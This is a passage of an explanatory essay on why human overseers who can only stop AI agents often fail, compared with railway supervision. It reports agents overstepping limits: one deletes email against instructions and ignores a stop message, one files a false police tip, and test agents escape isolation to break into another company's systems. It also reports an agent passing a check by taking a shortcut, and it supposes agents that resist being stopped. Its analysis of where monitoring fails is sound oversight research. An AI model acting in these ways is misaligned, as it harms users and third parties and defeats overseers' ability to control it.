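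Obvious errors may have briefly made people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the drop may be exaggerated. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. This agrees with the older finding that feedback helps, but everyone received feedback, so some of the gain could have come from practice.

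A stop-only overseer would probably do worse than these participants, who judged finished work and could take as long as they liked. An overseer can't spend 11 minutes testing a command that will run in two seconds. Four of the six tasks also contained errors, far more than users of a good agent would expect, and people tend to miss more faults when faults are rare. On the other hand, one participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that higher stakes would have led to more checking. The result also depends heavily on the error, as participants resolved 75% of the defects in the refund task and 8% in the hardest one.

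### Faults that look like ordinary work

An overseer could follow the agent's actions while it works, but there may be too much to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a 7,230-word log that would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

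Reading only the answer can also mislead. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the steps. The agent appeared to run normally throughout, so someone who could only stop it would have seen no reason to do so.

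Better attention can help a person watching an agent only to a limited extent, because they may need to reconstruct the agent's reasoning to know that anything is wrong. The task is easier for a person watching the track, who can recognise a fallen tree when they see one.

### Stopping too late, or not knowing

Even a user who is alarmed by what an agent is doing may not have a stop control that works. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to delete, but not to act without her approval. It began deleting messages anyway and continued after she told it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer where it was working and stop it there. Yue explained that her inbox was so large that the agent had condensed its record of the conversation to save space, and had lost her instruction to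 wait in the process.

Yue was attentive, recognised the fault and decided at once to stop the agent, but her attempt to stop it failed. A message that says "stop" is a request, because it works only if the agent reads it and acts on it. Ending the program from outside doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. A user who has only typed instructions may not learn this until they need to stop an agent.

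In other cases, nobody tries to stop the agent because nobody knows what it is doing. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In July, one version had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they objected that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. A stop button can't prevent an action that is discovered two months later. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which limits what the agent can reach without relying on anyone to watch it.

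An outsider may notice a problem with AI agents before the company running them does. Perez recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Around 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could block the attack on its own systems but had no control over the agents.

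### What 1,213 incidents can and can't show

Single cases don't show how common this is, so Perez tried to estimate it from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. He took 1,400 incidents and excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system.

| How the system stopped | Incidents |
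|---|---|
| Private decision, such as a company withdrawing a product | 76 |
| Order from a government agency | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| Technical cut-off inside the system, in real time | 32 |
| **All stops** | **241** |

Real-time technical stops, the type closest to a kill switch, made up 13% of the stops. In 340 of the 972 incidents that were not stopped, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the necessary legal authority or technology was missing.

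Perez counts a stop as available if anyone could have activated it, including by invoking a legal power. The 340 cases can therefore include regulators who took no action as well as inattentive operators with a stop button beside them, so the figure is weak evidence of how reliable stop-only overseers are.

The 80% can't be used to work out how often attempts to stop AI systems fail, because the database consists of reported trouble, and a quick stop that prevents any harm seldom makes the news. If people stopped 800 of 1,000 dangerous episodes in time, and the database picked up 2% of those and 30% of the other 200, it would contain 16 stopped episodes and 60 unstopped ones. About 79% of its entries would then show no stop, even though people had succeeded 80% of the time. The true reporting rates are unknown, so the figure can't be corrected for this difference.

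The classification of incidents adds further uncertainty. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident independently, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules he had fixed in advance. Before he did so, the models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60%. The figure of 340 depends on the feasibility judgement, the less reliable of the two. Perez also re-examined 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed the classification of five.

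Perez also seems to distinguish inconsistently between a stop and a later withdrawal. In 2016, a security robot in a shopping mall hit a small child, and the mall took its robots out of use within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, because the harm was already complete. But he does count Uber's suspension of its test programme after the death in Tempe, although that harm was also complete.

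The data are least informative about the systems most relevant here. Only 120 of the incidents involved what Perez classes as agents, and these include self-driving cars and robots. Incidents with agents ended in a stop more often than those with less autonomous systems, at 32% compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. In 35 of the incidents with agents, a stop was possible in principle but absent, and in 30 of these the missing element was technical, not legal. Six of those 30 involved software agents. The snapshot dates from May 2026, so it also omits the attack on Hugging Face.

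### How many agents one person can watch

A train driver supervises one train, but companies often hope that one person can look after several agents. Researchers who study people controlling groups of robots have a formula for this, which they call fan-out:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend on it before it can work alone again. If an agent can work for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can handle, is 10/2 + 1 = 6. While the person spends 2 minutes with each of the other five, the first agent finishes its 10 minutes and needs attention again.

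The formula suits agents that run out of work or get stuck, since little is lost when such an agent waits. A stop-only overseer has to catch faults, which can appear at any time. With six agents, the overseer looks at each one for 2 minutes out of every 12. Suppose a fault appears at a random moment and does its harm one minute later. The overseer can prevent the harm only if they are looking at that agent when the fault appears or turn to it within the minute. That is true for 3 minutes out of every 12, so at least 75% of such faults would do their harm before the overseer saw them, even if the overseer recognised every fault immediately.

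A better estimate starts from the time budget, which is the time between the first visible sign of a problem and the harm. If the budget is 60 seconds, and checking and stopping an agent takes 20 seconds in total, the overseer can safely leave each agent for only 40 seconds. The fan-out, or the number of agents one person can oversee, is then 40/20 + 1 = 3. If the budget is 20 seconds, the fan-out falls to 1, and the overseer can't look away at all. If the first visible sign is the harmful action itself, the overseer can't prevent the harm even when watching only one agent.

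These figures are still optimistic. They leave out the time the overseer needs to recall what each agent was supposed to be doing. In the first example, one extra minute would reduce the fan-out from 6 to about 4 (10/3 + 1). Some later versions of the formula include such delays. The figures also hold only if one look is enough to find a fault, but most participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed silent defects in a single finished program. The overseer must also be able to keep cycling through the agents for a whole shift without slowing down.

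An overseer can watch more agents if each one raises an alarm when it needs attention. But the overseer will then help only with faults that trigger the alarm.

### What carries over from the railways

Some findings from railways depend mainly on how people behave, so they should also apply to overseers of AI agents. People are likely to lose attention when a machine works properly and they have nothing to do. People who rarely see faults become reluctant to report them. A response made hundreds of times a day, such as cancelling a horn or approving a command, can become a habit. There is no obvious reason why software should be easier to watch than a train, and a scrolling log may well be duller than a view of the track.

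Other findings depend on conditions that railways have spent more than a century creating.

| Condition | Driver of an automatic train | Overseer of a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| What a hazard looks like | Often visible, such as an obstacle or another train | Often resembles ordinary work |
| Training | Trained and tested, and usually able to drive by hand | Often no training in oversight, and sometimes little knowledge of the task |
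| Stopping | Braking distance known in advance | The program can halt at once, but its effects may continue elsewhere |
| Machines per person | One | Sometimes several |

The largest difference between the railway simulators and overseeing an AI agent is how easily people can recognise a hazard. In the simulators, people usually had to notice something anyone would recognise as a problem once they saw it, such as a car on a crossing, and the experiments measured how late they reacted. An agent's overseer may look straight at a fault and judge it to be normal. The railway results therefore probably overstate how many of an agent's faults a person will notice.

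A train driver is also trained to know the route and the signals, and a railway can test that knowledge before letting anyone drive. The user of an AI agent may have chosen it because they can't do the task themselves. Programmers can at least read the code an agent writes, but someone who asks an agent to prepare a tax return may not know which entries are wrong.

Because a train's braking distance is known, engineers can calculate in advance whether an overseer could stop it in time, and lower the speed limit if not. There is no equivalent figure for an AI agent, whose next action could be harmless or irreversible. A robotaxi is more like a train, since its hazards are mostly visible, its braking distance is predictable and each monitor rides in a single car. Railway evidence therefore applies much more directly to the robotaxi monitors in Austin than to users of coding agents.

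In some ways, an AI agent is easier to oversee than a train. Stopping a coding agent for a minute usually does little harm, while stopping a full train delays everyone on it and behind it, so an agent's overseer should be able to act on weaker evidence. Software can also save copies of its earlier state, so people can undo many mistakes. And a company can replay a recorded fault to a hundred overseers to see how many would have stopped the agent, which no railway can do with a real collision.

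Finally, an agent may act to avoid being stopped. Railway experience offers no guidance on this, because a driver who brakes has to overcome only the train's weight and speed.
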